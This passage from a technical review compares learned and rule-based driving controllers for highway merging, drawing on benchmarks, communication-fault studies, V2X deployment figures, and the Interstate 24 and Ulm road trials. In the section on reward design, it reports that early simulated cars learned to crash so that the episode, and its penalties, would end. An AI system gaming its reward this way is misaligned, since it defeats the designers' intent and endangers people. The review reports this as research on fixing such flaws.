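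In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and tuned them for nuPlan by random search on 84 training scenarios. The strongest on nuPlan, a lattice planner, generates many smooth paths along the route and picks the best-scoring one that avoids a collision.

| Planner | Type | Standard set, replayed | Standard set, IDM | Hard set, replayed | Hard set, IDM |
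|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Written | 75.6 | 77.3 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Written | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| CaRL, main model | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| DriveRL | Learned | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

DriveRL leads throughout the table. On the hard set, it beats PDM-Closed by 24.9 points in replayed traffic and 14.0 among IDM cars, but researchers built that set from scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. *RAD-LAD* (2026), which presents a planner that beats PDM-Closed by replanning as it drives, points out that such benchmarks partly reflect PDM-Closed's fixed design. DriveRL still beats Look's planner, the best rule-based planner in the table, but by smaller margins of 14.7 and 9.9 points. Roughly 30% to 40% of its apparent advantage on the hard set therefore came from the choice of baseline.

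All these nuPlan planners receive the exact positions of other vehicles. Look also tested his planners on HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds extra cars, some of them on a collision course. He kept the perception of UniAD, a system that learned to drive from human recordings, and replaced its planner with each of the sixteen textbook planners. Nine scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, and the worst lowered it to 26.2.

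A researcher could have reached either conclusion, depending on which of the sixteen they picked as "the rule-based baseline". UniAD is also old by now, and at least one newer learned system scores higher than all sixteen on the same scenarios.

This evidence doesn't establish whether learned or rule-based policies merge better, because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and Jaeger and colleagues did not study the particular problems of high-speed motorway driving. The nuPlan results do show that a gain over plain IDM means little until someone has tested a stronger rule-based baseline.

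### The case for learning

A rule-based controller may need retuning at every site. The IDM values that Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted to a congested American highway did worse than the default values on German motorways. Look found the same problem with whole planners. His best design on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on the standard nuPlan set, while the lattice planner that did best on nuPlan barely beat UniAD on HUGSIM. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, by contrast, ran a single policy on three benchmarks without retraining and beat the previous best result on each.

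Generalizing this way requires a lot of varied training. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies collided in 46.6% of scenarios with IDM traffic when trained on 10 maps, 10.1% when trained on 1,000 maps and 7.6% when trained on 50,000. Most merge policies are trained on only one or two road layouts, so they may need retraining for a new ramp, just as a rule needs retuning.

Tuning also becomes harder when many cars interact. The best headway for one CAV depends on how the others drive, and the best politeness setting in MOBIL depends on how many CAVs there are. Ten possible values for each of IDM's six parameters and MOBIL's three give a billion combinations. Engineers can avoid trying them all by giving every CAV the same settings, scoring the traffic as a whole and using a search algorithm to sample the options, much as Ivanchev and colleagues did with two and four parameters. It remains unclear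 how well this works at a busy merge with several lanes.

The stronger objection to written rules is that tuning cannot fix some of their failures. Plain IDM does not respond to a car on the ramp, whatever its headway setting. Engineers have to notice the gap and extend the model, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did with their cooperative version, and each extension covers only the cases the engineers thought of. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* proposes a compromise in which PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its options fail, and a learned policy then takes over.

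Merge studies may also underestimate learned policies by training them too briefly. In one of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' tests, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, cars could avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but those that had to cross several lanes did not get through. After 10 billion steps they sometimes did, and every car merged reliably only after 100 billion. An ordinary on-ramp is easier, but a policy trained for a million steps may still be as far from its best performance as an untuned baseline is from its own.

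### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test starts with a baseline designed for merging, such as cooperative IDM or the predictive controller that Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues tested. It should include several hand-written designs, because Look's results varied widely from one design to the next.

Each side then gets the same number of simulated merges for development, say 2 million, counting abandoned training runs and every reward or parameter setting that researchers tried. For a written controller, researchers could test 1,500 settings on 1,000 merges each and use the remaining half million to retest the best few. The rule will probably stop improving well before the merges run out, while a network may still be getting better at the end. Plotting performance against the number of merges used would show this, and a road authority could use the plot to judge what to expect from a smaller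 project.

A fair comparison has to apply any safety filter to both the rule-based and learned policies, with the same margins. Testing each policy with and without the filter is enough to separate the filter's effect. If the two filtered policies collide equally often but the learned one causes less delay, learning has improved efficiency and the filter probably accounts for most of the safety. Researchers should also report how often the filter intervenes, since a policy that needs constant correction will be uncomfortable to ride in.

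The final test should use ramps, traffic levels and driver models that neither side used during development. At least one driver model should come from recorded merges and include a realistic reaction time. Before comparing policies, the researchers should run the simulated human drivers alone and check their crash rate. The simulated drivers would have to complete about 3,700 merges without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that their crash rate is no higher than even the inflated San Francisco figure of 0.08% per merge.

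Finally, studies should report the whole frontier of collisions against delay for both learned and rule-based policies. Changing a rule's headway is enough to get each new point, but a learned policy normally has to be retrained, which may be why studies tend to show a single point. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided retraining by randomly varying the reward weights during training and giving the network each car's weights as an input. The trained network can then drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights it receives. The frontier of a merge policy trained this way could be traced almost as easily as IDM's.

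## Lost messages, unfamiliar roads and unfamiliar drivers

In most simulated merge tests, radio messages arrive on time with correct data, the ramp is the one the policy trained on, and other drivers follow a familiar model. Any of these can differ on a real road. A hand-calibrated controller usually has an explicit term for whatever has changed, so engineers can calculate the effect. With a neural network, they mostly have to find it by testing.

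### Falling back to ordinary cruise control

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses the radio only to receive the acceleration of the car ahead. If messages stop, the controller can drop the acceleration term and continue as ordinary adaptive cruise control, which needs only the car's own sensors.

A car that loses messages must also lengthen its gap. With FHWA's constants, ordinary cruise control amplifies disturbances at any headway under 1.52 seconds. At a headway of 0.6 seconds, a speed fluctuation that repeats about every half minute grows by 8% from each car to the next and more than doubles over ten cars. At 25 metres per second, a car has to drop back 23 metres to increase its headway from 0.6 to 1.52 seconds, which takes about 12 seconds if it travels 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. Meanwhile, it has a short gap and no early warning of braking.

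Late messages cause smaller errors. A receiver can assume that the sender has kept its speed since the message left, as Wu and colleagues' cars do. If the sender has been braking at 6 metres per second squared, its estimated position is wrong by 3 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 3 metres after a full second. At ten messages a second, losing 20% of them at random would almost never cause a one-second gap. But real losses tend to cluster, because a lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next.

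### Missing inputs in a neural network

Most networks take a fixed number of inputs, so something has to fill the place of a lost message. In their 2025 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for CAV Cooperative Merging Considering Communication Failure*, Fan and Chung filled it with zeros. They trained five CAVs in the SUMO simulator to merge from a single-lane ramp onto a two-lane main road. The other half of the traffic was human-driven cars that also broadcast their positions. Each CAV received data on its six nearest neighbours, along with lane statistics from a roadside unit.

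Zeros replaced lost messages and also filled the empty places when a CAV had fewer than six neighbours, so a lost message about a car 10 metres away looked the same as an empty space. If each message has a 20% chance of being lost, a CAV with six neighbours misses at least one neighbour's message 74% of the time. An extra input that distinguishes "no message" from "no car" would remove the ambiguity, at least for cars that the CAV already knew about.

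When 20% of the data was lost during training, performance fell only slightly if the losses affected the CAVs but not the critic, the network that evaluates their actions. It fell much further when the critic lost data too. Developers can avoid the second problem by training in simulation, because the critic is used only during training and the simulator can give it complete data.

When 40% of messages were lost, the collision rate changed relatively little, but average speed fell and merges took longer. Fan and Chung attribute this pattern to their reward, which deducted 200 points for a collision and 100 for running out of time. Adding an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each input, recovered some of the lost speed.

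### Wrong positions and speeds

A wrong value can do more harm than a missing one, because nothing marks it as unreliable. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) simulated four CAVs on a single-lane road with a single-lane ramp. At random, one car received a false position and speed for one of its neighbours.

The researchers trained a second network to choose the size of these errors, within a limit, to reduce the cars' total reward. They also gave the driving policy a memory, so that it can use a neighbour's recent movements to estimate whether the latest reading is false and what the true values are. If a car seems to jump 6 metres forward in one step, for example, the reading is probably false.

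Averaged over six training runs, the plain policy collided in 11.3% of tests without faults. When trained and tested with the deliberately chosen faults, it collided in 22.9%, compared with 12.5% for the full method. Shi and colleagues describe the full method's result as close to fault-free performance, but the 11.3% was measured on the plain policy. The next table gives the percentage of tests with a collision for the best training run of each method, all trained with faults.

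| Test condition | Full method | Without memory | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 2.4 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Random faults | 10.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Faults chosen to exploit that policy | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.6 |

The full method was clearly the safest, but random faults more than quadrupled its collision rate. The memory detected 95.8% of false readings and rarely raised a false alarm. It was less good at correcting the false readings, reducing the average position error from 9.1 metres to 3.4, which is still most of a car's length. It also took longer to detect errors that grew gradually.

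Random faults caused about as many collisions as faults chosen by the second network, because that network was trained to lower the reward and could do so by delaying the cars as well as by causing collisions. The test with chosen faults is therefore not a worst case for safety.

Shi and colleagues did not test a rule-based controller, so their results don't show that learned policies are more fragile than written rules. A written rule would also respond to false data. If the average errors in their study made the car ahead seem 9.1 metres further away and 3.5 metres per second faster, FHWA's cruise control would accelerate by an extra 2.9 metres per second squared. That is dangerous, but an engineer can calculate the extra acceleration in advance and limit it.

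### Messages from the wrong car

Even a correct message is of little use if the CAV cannot identify which car sent it. According to Liu and colleagues, radar locates a neighbour to within about 0.1 metres, while the GPS position in a radio message is typically off by 1 to 5 metres. In close traffic, one message could therefore match several cars. A CACC car that wrongly attributed a message from the next lane to its leader might brake when the car in that lane braked, or miss the early warning when its real leader braked.

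Liu and colleagues' identification system compares radar and GPS distances until the differences are consistent with ordinary measurement error. This takes about 3.5 seconds, in which a car at 25 metres per second travels 88 metres. On a ramp, the comparison can start only once the CAV has a clear view of the main road. They note that earlier work on cooperative merging ignored this delay.

They measured how much it worsened performance, using hand-written controllers in their dangerous merging cases. The table gives averages for 100 pairs of cars that met in the earlier of two merging areas. The last column shows how strongly the ramp car accelerated and braked.

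| Control | Time gap at merge | Ramp car's fuel | Acceleration, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paths | 0.60 s | 104 mL | 1.01 |
| Ramp car using sensors only | 1.77 s | 113 mL | 2.01 |
| Cooperation after identification | 1.80 s | 92 mL | 1.08 |
| Immediate cooperation | 1.80 s | 87 mL | 0.96 |

Without cooperation, the ramp car kept almost the same average gap but had a much rougher ride. Dense traffic may not have gaps of 1.8 seconds, the target, and the researchers left this problem to future work. They suggest a roadside unit that detects every car, including those without radios, and broadcasts their positions before the ramp car can see them.

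Someone could also send false messages deliberately. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) describes a system of digital certificates that lets a receiver check whether a message comes from an authorised device. A certificate cannot guarantee that the contents are true, since an authorised device can be faulty or under an attacker's control. Expired certificates can also interfere with genuine messages. A CAV can check a message against its own sensor readings, but not when the message concerns a car hidden from view, which is when the radio would help most. Both written and learned controllers therefore need a limit on how far an unconfirmed message can change their driving.

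### Ramps unlike the training ramp

A policy trained on one ramp can learn to rely on details that don't apply to other ramps. Fan and Chung's network takes road and lane identification numbers as inputs. On another ramp, the same number could refer to a different kind of lane, or the ramp might have numbers that were not in the training data.

Distances can cause the same problem. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) give each car its distance to a merging point fixed at 180 metres. If cars always start within 180 metres of that point, they get no training in what to do at 300. A car covers 180 metres in 12 seconds at the paper's desired speed of 15 metres per second, but in only 6 seconds at a motorway speed of 30, so a policy that has learned to begin adjusting at a certain distance would start too late at the higher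 speed.

Xu and colleagues' safest unfiltered policies had about twelve times as many collisions per kilometre on a new map as on a familiar one, even though the policies' inputs seemed general.

An engineer can enter a new ramp's length directly into a written rule, but the rule's other parameters may still suit the old road better. Developers can train a neural network on many layouts, using inputs that mean the same thing on every road, such as the length of acceleration lane remaining. Yan and Liu also tested their policy on recorded traffic from Interstate 80 in California, but they had matched the simulated road to that site, so the test provides little evidence about new layouts.

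### Neighbours that never brake

Yan and Liu's main test changed the drivers instead of the road. They trained the ramp car and eight main-road cars together in what they call a Markov potential game. Each car has its own reward, but a single function $\Phi$, the potential, records the effect of any one car's change of policy:

$$\Delta J_i = \Delta \Phi$$

Here $\Delta J_i$ is the change in car $i$'s expected total reward when it alone switches to a new policy, and $\Delta \Phi$ is the resulting change in the potential. A switch that increases one car's expected reward raises $\Phi$ by the same amount. Training can therefore increase $\Phi$ until the cars reach a Nash equilibrium, where no car can gain by changing its policy alone.

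Yan and Liu argue that a game has this property if each car's reward combines terms about the car itself, such as speed and comfort, with terms that two cars share equally, such as a penalty for being close. Their proof treats the other cars' paths as unaffected when one car changes its policy. This seems to assume that the other cars do not react, which is hard to reconcile with merging. An equilibrium policy is a best response to neighbours who follow their own equilibrium policies, so it gives no assurance when neighbours behave differently.

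They tested the policy in 500 scenarios with three kinds of neighbour: cars using the learned policy, cars using IDM, and cars that held a constant speed. For comparison, they trained a single car among IDM neighbours. The collision counts are averages over five training runs, and speeds are in metres per second.

| Neighbours | Collisions, trained together | Speed | Collisions, trained alone | Speed |
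|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| IDM | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 2.1 |

When neighbouring cars held a constant speed, the policy trained with other cars crashed in 3.1% of scenarios while averaging less than 7 kilometres per hour. Driving slowly did not make it safe, perhaps because a slow car that has just merged depends on the car behind to brake. Training several cars together made almost no difference here, with 77 crashes over all five runs compared with 78 for the car trained alone.

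Even replacing learned neighbours with IDM ones halved the first policy's speed, although it caused no collisions. Testing only among learned neighbours would have missed both effects. The constant-speed test is harsh because few drivers would hold their speed all the way into a collision, but a distracted driver can hold speed for several seconds.

In 100 merges among the recorded Interstate 80 traffic, the policy trained with other cars had no collisions, while the policy trained alone averaged 3.6. This is better evidence for training cars together. But the recorded drivers had already responded to a real car merging at that place and time, so the traffic may already have had a suitable gap.

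Written rules can depend on other drivers too. MOBIL's safety limit caps the predicted braking of the car behind the gap, and the prediction is wrong if that driver is looking at a phone. An engineer can find this assumption in the rule and lower the limit, but the vehicle will then accept fewer gaps.

### How much V2X exists in 2026

The clearest figures come from China, which had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to the Chinese news report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). In the first half of the year, 344,000 of the passenger cars delivered there, or 4.03%, had factory-fitted C-V2X, the form of V2X based on mobile-phone standards. If the same share of all cars on the road had it, two randomly chosen cars would both be equipped about one time in 600. The true share is presumably lower, because most cars on the road are older.

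A draft Chinese standard would require C-V2X in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. An unnamed industry source told a reporter that work had begun on a wider mandate.

Much of the US deployment consists of local projects. USDOT lists pilots with about 320 vehicles in Wyoming and 1,800 on-board units in Columbus, Ohio. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reports a federal grant to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units with about 400 vehicles in Maricopa County, Arizona. In 2025 Atlanta became the first American "Day One Deployment District" for C-V2X, according to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An older forecast in Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* was that only 16% of vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X.

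Some basic safety services already operate in Europe, but 5GAA, an industry association that promotes C-V2X, reports that policy is fragmented and that there has been no harmonised progress on direct radio links between vehicles. The association is still studying how two radio technologies could share the frequencies reserved for road safety.

Many of these systems also do less than a cooperative merge requires. The Wyoming vehicles received weather warnings, recommended speeds and notices of road closures, and China's new-car safety tests for C-V2X cover warnings about hazards such as a likely rear-end collision. A car that can warn its driver of a hazard may not be able to agree with another car on who goes first. For now, a merging controller intended for ordinary roads has to rely on its own sensors alone for most merges.

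## Trials on real roads

Two trials have put learned controllers for connected vehicles into ordinary traffic. One used about 100 cars to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves on an American motorway. The other coordinated the order in which three cars went through a German junction. Neither tested a learned highway merge, but both involved problems that a merging policy would also face on real roads.

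### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a consortium led by American universities, sent 100 modified cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The project aimed to save fuel by letting stop-and-go waves die out in the gaps ahead of these cars.

Using a controlled car to damp stop-and-go waves had already worked on a test track. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes 21 or 22 cars driving around a 260-metre circle, with one of them controlled. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that a hand-written controller called FollowerStopper reduced the variation in speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. The controller holds a chosen speed and slows down only when the gap becomes too short. On a ring, however, the same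 wave keeps returning to the controlled car, and drivers cannot overtake or cut in as they can on a motorway.

The drivers on Interstate 24 steered, and software controlled only the speed. Each car sent its position and speed to a server every second and received a target speed in return, but the cars did not exchange messages with one another. The server also used commercial traffic data, which gave the average speed on each half-mile of road about three minutes late. A traffic wave moving at 15 kilometres per hour travels 750 metres in that time, so the server had to estimate where the wave had moved.

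### Training behind a recorded car

The researchers drove an instrumented car along the motorway and recorded its speed, then made the first car in a single-lane simulation repeat the recording, rather than simulating the full motorway. The learning car followed, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it, which used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with settings that made traffic waves grow. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the main training data consisted of 60 recordings, covering 772 kilometres and 8.8 hours.

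This method gives the policy real waves to smooth without calibrating thousands of simulated cars. But with a single lane, no other car can move into the gap that the policy opens. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of lane changes on an earlier version of the policy by adding cars that cut in and out at rates based on Interstate 24 data. With 4% of cars controlled, the gain in miles per gallon fell from 20% to 15% on one recording and from 17% to 8% on another. Throughput also fell by 5% on the first recording, which matters on a full road.

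The researchers revised the reward several times. The first version only penalized fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash, presumably because a crash ended the episode and its penalties. The researchers then added a fixed bonus for every step and a penalty for gaps outside an allowed range, but the crashes continued. The crashes stopped only after the researchers lengthened the training episodes and also counted the fuel used by the 24 following cars. The policy then kept the largest allowed gap, so the next version added a small penalty for larger gaps.

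### What the cars' own cruise control still did

The early policies chose an acceleration directly. The policy deployed on the Nissan Rogues, which made up 97 of the cars according to Lee and colleagues, could only adjust the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. It chose a maximum speed and a following gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. A small computer then imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

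The policy's input indicated whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not how far away it was. The Nissan's own system measured the distance and controlled when the car braked. That system therefore acted much like a safety filter, and the trial gives little evidence about how safely the policy would drive without it.

Another written rule limited the speed setting the policy could request to between 20 and 73 miles per hour. The setting could also be at most 15 miles per hour below or 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second. The researchers added this limit after drivers commented on the ride.

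A few Toyotas in the fleet accepted direct acceleration commands and used a different controller. These commands gave the researchers finer control but overrode commands from the cars' safety systems, so the software needed its own protection against rear-end collisions.

### The learned policy against written ones

Before the test, the researchers compared 12 controllers in simulation, each with two versions of the server's speed planner. Five controllers were learned, six were versions of MicroAccel, a controller that does not use RL, and one was a simple set of written rules. The table compares each controller with simulated human drivers, using one of the speed planners and with 4% of cars controlled. It includes the MicroAccel version that saved the most fuel in stop-and-go traffic.

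| Controller | Fuel saved, stop-and-go traffic | Throughput, bottleneck | Speed, free-flowing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroAccel | 12.2% | +13.2% | −15.4% |
| RL, low-speed network | 23.2% | +14.3% | −34.3% |
| RL, high-speed network | −2.8% | +13.2% | +0.4% |
| RL, both networks (deployed) | 23.0% | +14.7% | +0.4% |

The low-speed network saved nearly twice as much fuel as MicroAccel, but it slowed free-flowing traffic by a third. The deployed controller avoided this by switching to the high-speed network above 60 miles per hour. That switch is a hand-written rule, and a similar one might have stopped MicroAccel from slowing free-flowing traffic. The bottleneck results differ little between controllers. Even the high-speed network, which saved no fuel in stop-and-go traffic, raised throughput by 13%.

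Jang and colleagues based these results on only two recorded lead-car journeys and used the same results to choose the controller. The advantage over MicroAccel could therefore be smaller on new recordings. The road test could not show whether the advantage holds, because nearly the whole fleet used the learned policy.

### A week of faults and fixes

On Monday, more than 80 Nissans drove with ordinary cruise control while five ran the learned policy. Those five were slow to carry out commands, and the server sent them only default target speeds. The speed setting also jumped to 59 miles per hour when a car had stopped. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday.

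More than 80 cars used the learned policy on Wednesday, but the server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all because requests for target speeds took more and more computing. The researchers fixed this by storing recent answers, and on Friday, with 100 cars on the learned policy, they recorded no new problems.

None of these faults was in the network's training. One was in the check on a car's direction, which was needed because the policy was supposed to operate only on the westbound side. The software compared successive GPS positions. In a jam, small GPS errors made stationary cars appear to move backwards. The final version compared the last ten positions with a map of the road and took a majority vote.

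### What the cameras could show

The test used a 4.2-mile stretch of road where 276 cameras record every vehicle. The cameras produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but the average track was only 311 metres long because the software often lost a car between cameras or under a bridge.

Even with so much data, Jang and colleagues could not determine how much fuel the test saved, because nobody knows how traffic would have moved on the same mornings without the test cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. They did compare Friday with Tuesday, when the main fleet stayed parked, and found less variation in speed on Friday, but Tuesday's weather may explain part of the difference.

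Their main analysis therefore compared vehicles by their distance behind a test car. If the test cars smoothed traffic, vehicles close behind one should have driven more steadily than those further back, and from Wednesday to Friday they did. On Friday, the researchers also measured how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic, using the determinant of their covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area over which the values spread is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller close to the test cars.

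This supports the idea that the cars damped waves, but other explanations are possible. Test cars drove in assigned lanes, so nearby vehicles may have been in calmer lanes to begin with. Each distance band contained more than 2.5 million data points, but thousands of them could come from a single wave, so the number of independent observations is much smaller. The data also include Thursday, when the server often failed to provide target speeds.

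The fuel result is harder to interpret because vehicles closer behind a test car burned less fuel per second but also drove more slowly. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and burning 1 millilitre of fuel per second would use 50 millilitres per kilometre, while one travelling at 16 metres per second and burning 0.85 millilitres per second would use 53. A lower rate per second therefore does not prove that the same journeys used less fuel.

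The cameras could not measure fuel use directly, so the researchers estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes tests of such estimates against real cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive on the spot. More accurate fuel estimates would still not show what effect the test cars had. Randomly switching the learned policy on and off over several weeks would be a fairer test of that.

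Later work on the same road has taken other approaches. Ji and colleagues used recordings from nine weeks of 2024 to estimate how much virtual smoothing vehicles could reduce emissions. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that sets speed limits for human drivers on Interstate 24.

### Three cars at a German junction

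The German trial comes closer to merging because the cars had to coordinate which went first. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two planners at a T-junction without traffic lights in Ulm-Lehr, where speed limits are 30 and 40 kilometres per hour. Roadside sensors tracked all vehicles, and a nearby server sent each CAV a time window for crossing. The CAV still planned its own path and checked that it could meet the window safely.

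The optimising planner predicts traffic over the next 15 seconds for different crossing orders and picks the order that keeps it moving best. The RL planner uses a graph neural network, which represents vehicles as points and possible conflicts as links between them. Neither planner can determine which way a human driver will turn, so both allow for every possible conflict.

The optimising planner is only partly hand-written. Its predictions use two small neural networks, one trained by RL to estimate acceleration and another trained on recorded drivers to estimate which gaps they accept. The comparison is therefore between using learning to predict other drivers and using it to choose the manoeuvre.

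The researchers first simulated 480 starting situations with up to eight vehicles. As a baseline, they used CAVs that shared sensor data but followed ordinary priority rules. This baseline is strong because its cars had the same motion-planning software and could approach the junction without slowing down to see around corners.

When all vehicles were CAVs, both planners shortened the median crossing time and eliminated most stops on the side road. In mixed traffic, where half the vehicles were human-driven, the planners found a cooperative manoeuvre in only about a third of situations, and the gains were smaller. The optimising planner saved more time in CAV-only traffic and was clearly better at preventing side-road stops in mixed traffic.

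The optimiser's advantage came with smaller safety margins. The table gives the percentage of simulated situations that crossed a danger threshold: a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds, a required deceleration (DRAC) above 3.4 metres per second squared, or a post-encroachment time (PET) below 1 second. The researchers calculated DRAC assuming that all other vehicles suddenly braked, so it is stricter than the usual version.

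| Planner | CAVs only: TTC | DRAC | PET | Mixed traffic: TTC | DRAC | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising | 2.9 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 4.3 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| RL | 1.7 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| Priority rules | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 18.5 |

The RL planner looks much safer than the optimiser, especially by PET, but the optimiser allows one car to enter the conflict area the moment another leaves, a PET of zero. The table has no results for longer required gaps, so it does not show which planner offers the better compromise. Klimke and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to trends and make no claim about absolute risk.

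In the road trial, three CAVs with safety drivers on board approached a junction from different directions. The first was on the main road and had priority. The second needed to turn left across the first car's path, and the third needed to turn right from the side road into the lane ahead of the first car, which is similar to a slow merge. If the first car slowed down, the other two could turn at the same time.

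The researchers drove this manoeuvre five times under ordinary priority rules, 12 times with the optimiser and 20 times with the RL planner. With either planner, the two cars that normally had to wait saved about 7 seconds each, while the priority car rarely lost more than 2 seconds. Average speed rose from below 5 metres per second to about 7.5. The gain is large compared with the variations in starting conditions, but there were only five baseline runs.

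These results show that both planners can work with real radios, sensors and cars when three CAVs arrive at the right moment. They do not show how often such moments occur, and they do not give a success rate because the evaluation used runs in which the automated system was successfully engaged.

The road runs have no TTC, DRAC or PET figures. The three cars used different motion-planning software, which the researchers had not yet fully tuned to meet the crossing times, so these figures would have reflected the tuning as well as the planners. The road test therefore supports the time savings but does not check the simulated safety results.

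### Delays in the engine and brakes

A simulated car can change its acceleration instantly, but a real one needs time to receive the command and build up engine power or brake pressure. A simple model is

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = u(t-d) - a(t)$$

where $u$ is the commanded acceleration, $a$ the actual one, $d$ the delay before anything happens and $\tau$ how gradually the response builds up. Suppose both $d$ and $\tau$ are half a second and the policy commands braking at 3 metres per second squared. After one second, an ideal car has slowed by 3 metres per second, but this car has slowed by only 0.55. A merging policy trained on the ideal car would tend to brake too late.

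The early CIRCLES policies were trained as if the car carried out acceleration commands instantly. For the later ones, the researchers added a model of the cruise control, which they had fitted to a Nissan Leaf and assumed was close enough for the other cars. The low-speed network also received the speeds it had commanded over the previous ten steps. A policy can use these to account for commands the car has not yet carried out, and so avoid repeatedly commanding more braking.

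### Noisy sensors

Software can amplify sensor errors. CIRCLES calculated acceleration from the change in speed over a tenth of a second, so an error of 0.1 metres per second in one reading could produce an error of 1 metre per second squared. The researchers averaged four successive estimates, which reduces that error to 0.25 metres per second squared. But the average partly reflects the car's acceleration a few tenths of a second earlier.

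Developers can also add errors during training so that the policy learns not to rely on exact readings. Jang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a policy on a simulated roundabout with slightly noisy sensors, then transferred it directly to a small-scale model road network. A scale-model test involves real sensors and delays at little risk, but it cannot reproduce a full-sized car's weight or its grip at motorway speed.

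### Training for more than one car

Randomised training extends this idea to the vehicle itself. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies a simulated car's mass, air resistance, engine power, engine response and tyre grip. The learned policy drives the third car in a line and is meant to damp the speed changes of the first car, which follows a standard driving cycle.

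Variation in tyre grip matters because it changes a car's stopping distance. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car travelling at 25 metres per second can stop in about 40 metres. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs about 80. A policy trained only on the dry road could leave far too little room on the slippery one. A policy trained on both that cannot detect which one it is on may have to keep the longer distance everywhere, which reduces throughput. A policy that adapts to the conditions can avoid some of this loss of throughput if it detects a change in grip before it has to brake hard.

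### Testing in stages

CIRCLES first converted the trained network into a format that the cars' computers could run. The researchers gave the original and converted versions the same inputs and checked that the outputs matched. They then drove individual cars with a laptop connected and found many bugs. An earlier trial on Interstate 24 had used four cars with learned controllers.

During the main test, a few cars ran the next day's software while the rest of the fleet ran the current version. This limited how many cars a new fault could affect. But because the software changed from day to day, the days were harder to compare.

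Before testing a policy on public roads, engineers can also test it in a real car that responds to simulated traffic. This method, called vehicle-in-the-loop testing, includes the real car's delays and braking without putting other drivers at risk. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) used it on a 74-vehicle, single-lane circuit. In one of the tests, model predictive control drove the real car and five simulated CAVs. Engineers could test a learned merge in the same way, with a real car on an empty track and simulated traffic on the main road, and count the failed merges.

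## How much evidence is needed before deployment

The trials on Interstate 24 and in Ulm-Lehr were far too short to measure how often a controller causes a serious crash. Human drivers crash so rarely that a controller several times as dangerous could easily drive in motorway traffic for a week without an accident. Developers therefore need either an enormous amount of driving or a way to learn more from each test.

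### The distance a test fleet would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles must drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

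A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered tests that allow for some failures. The table gives the miles needed for three human benchmark rates, expressed per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show | 1.09 deaths | 77 reported injuries | 190 reported crashes |
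|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human, with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

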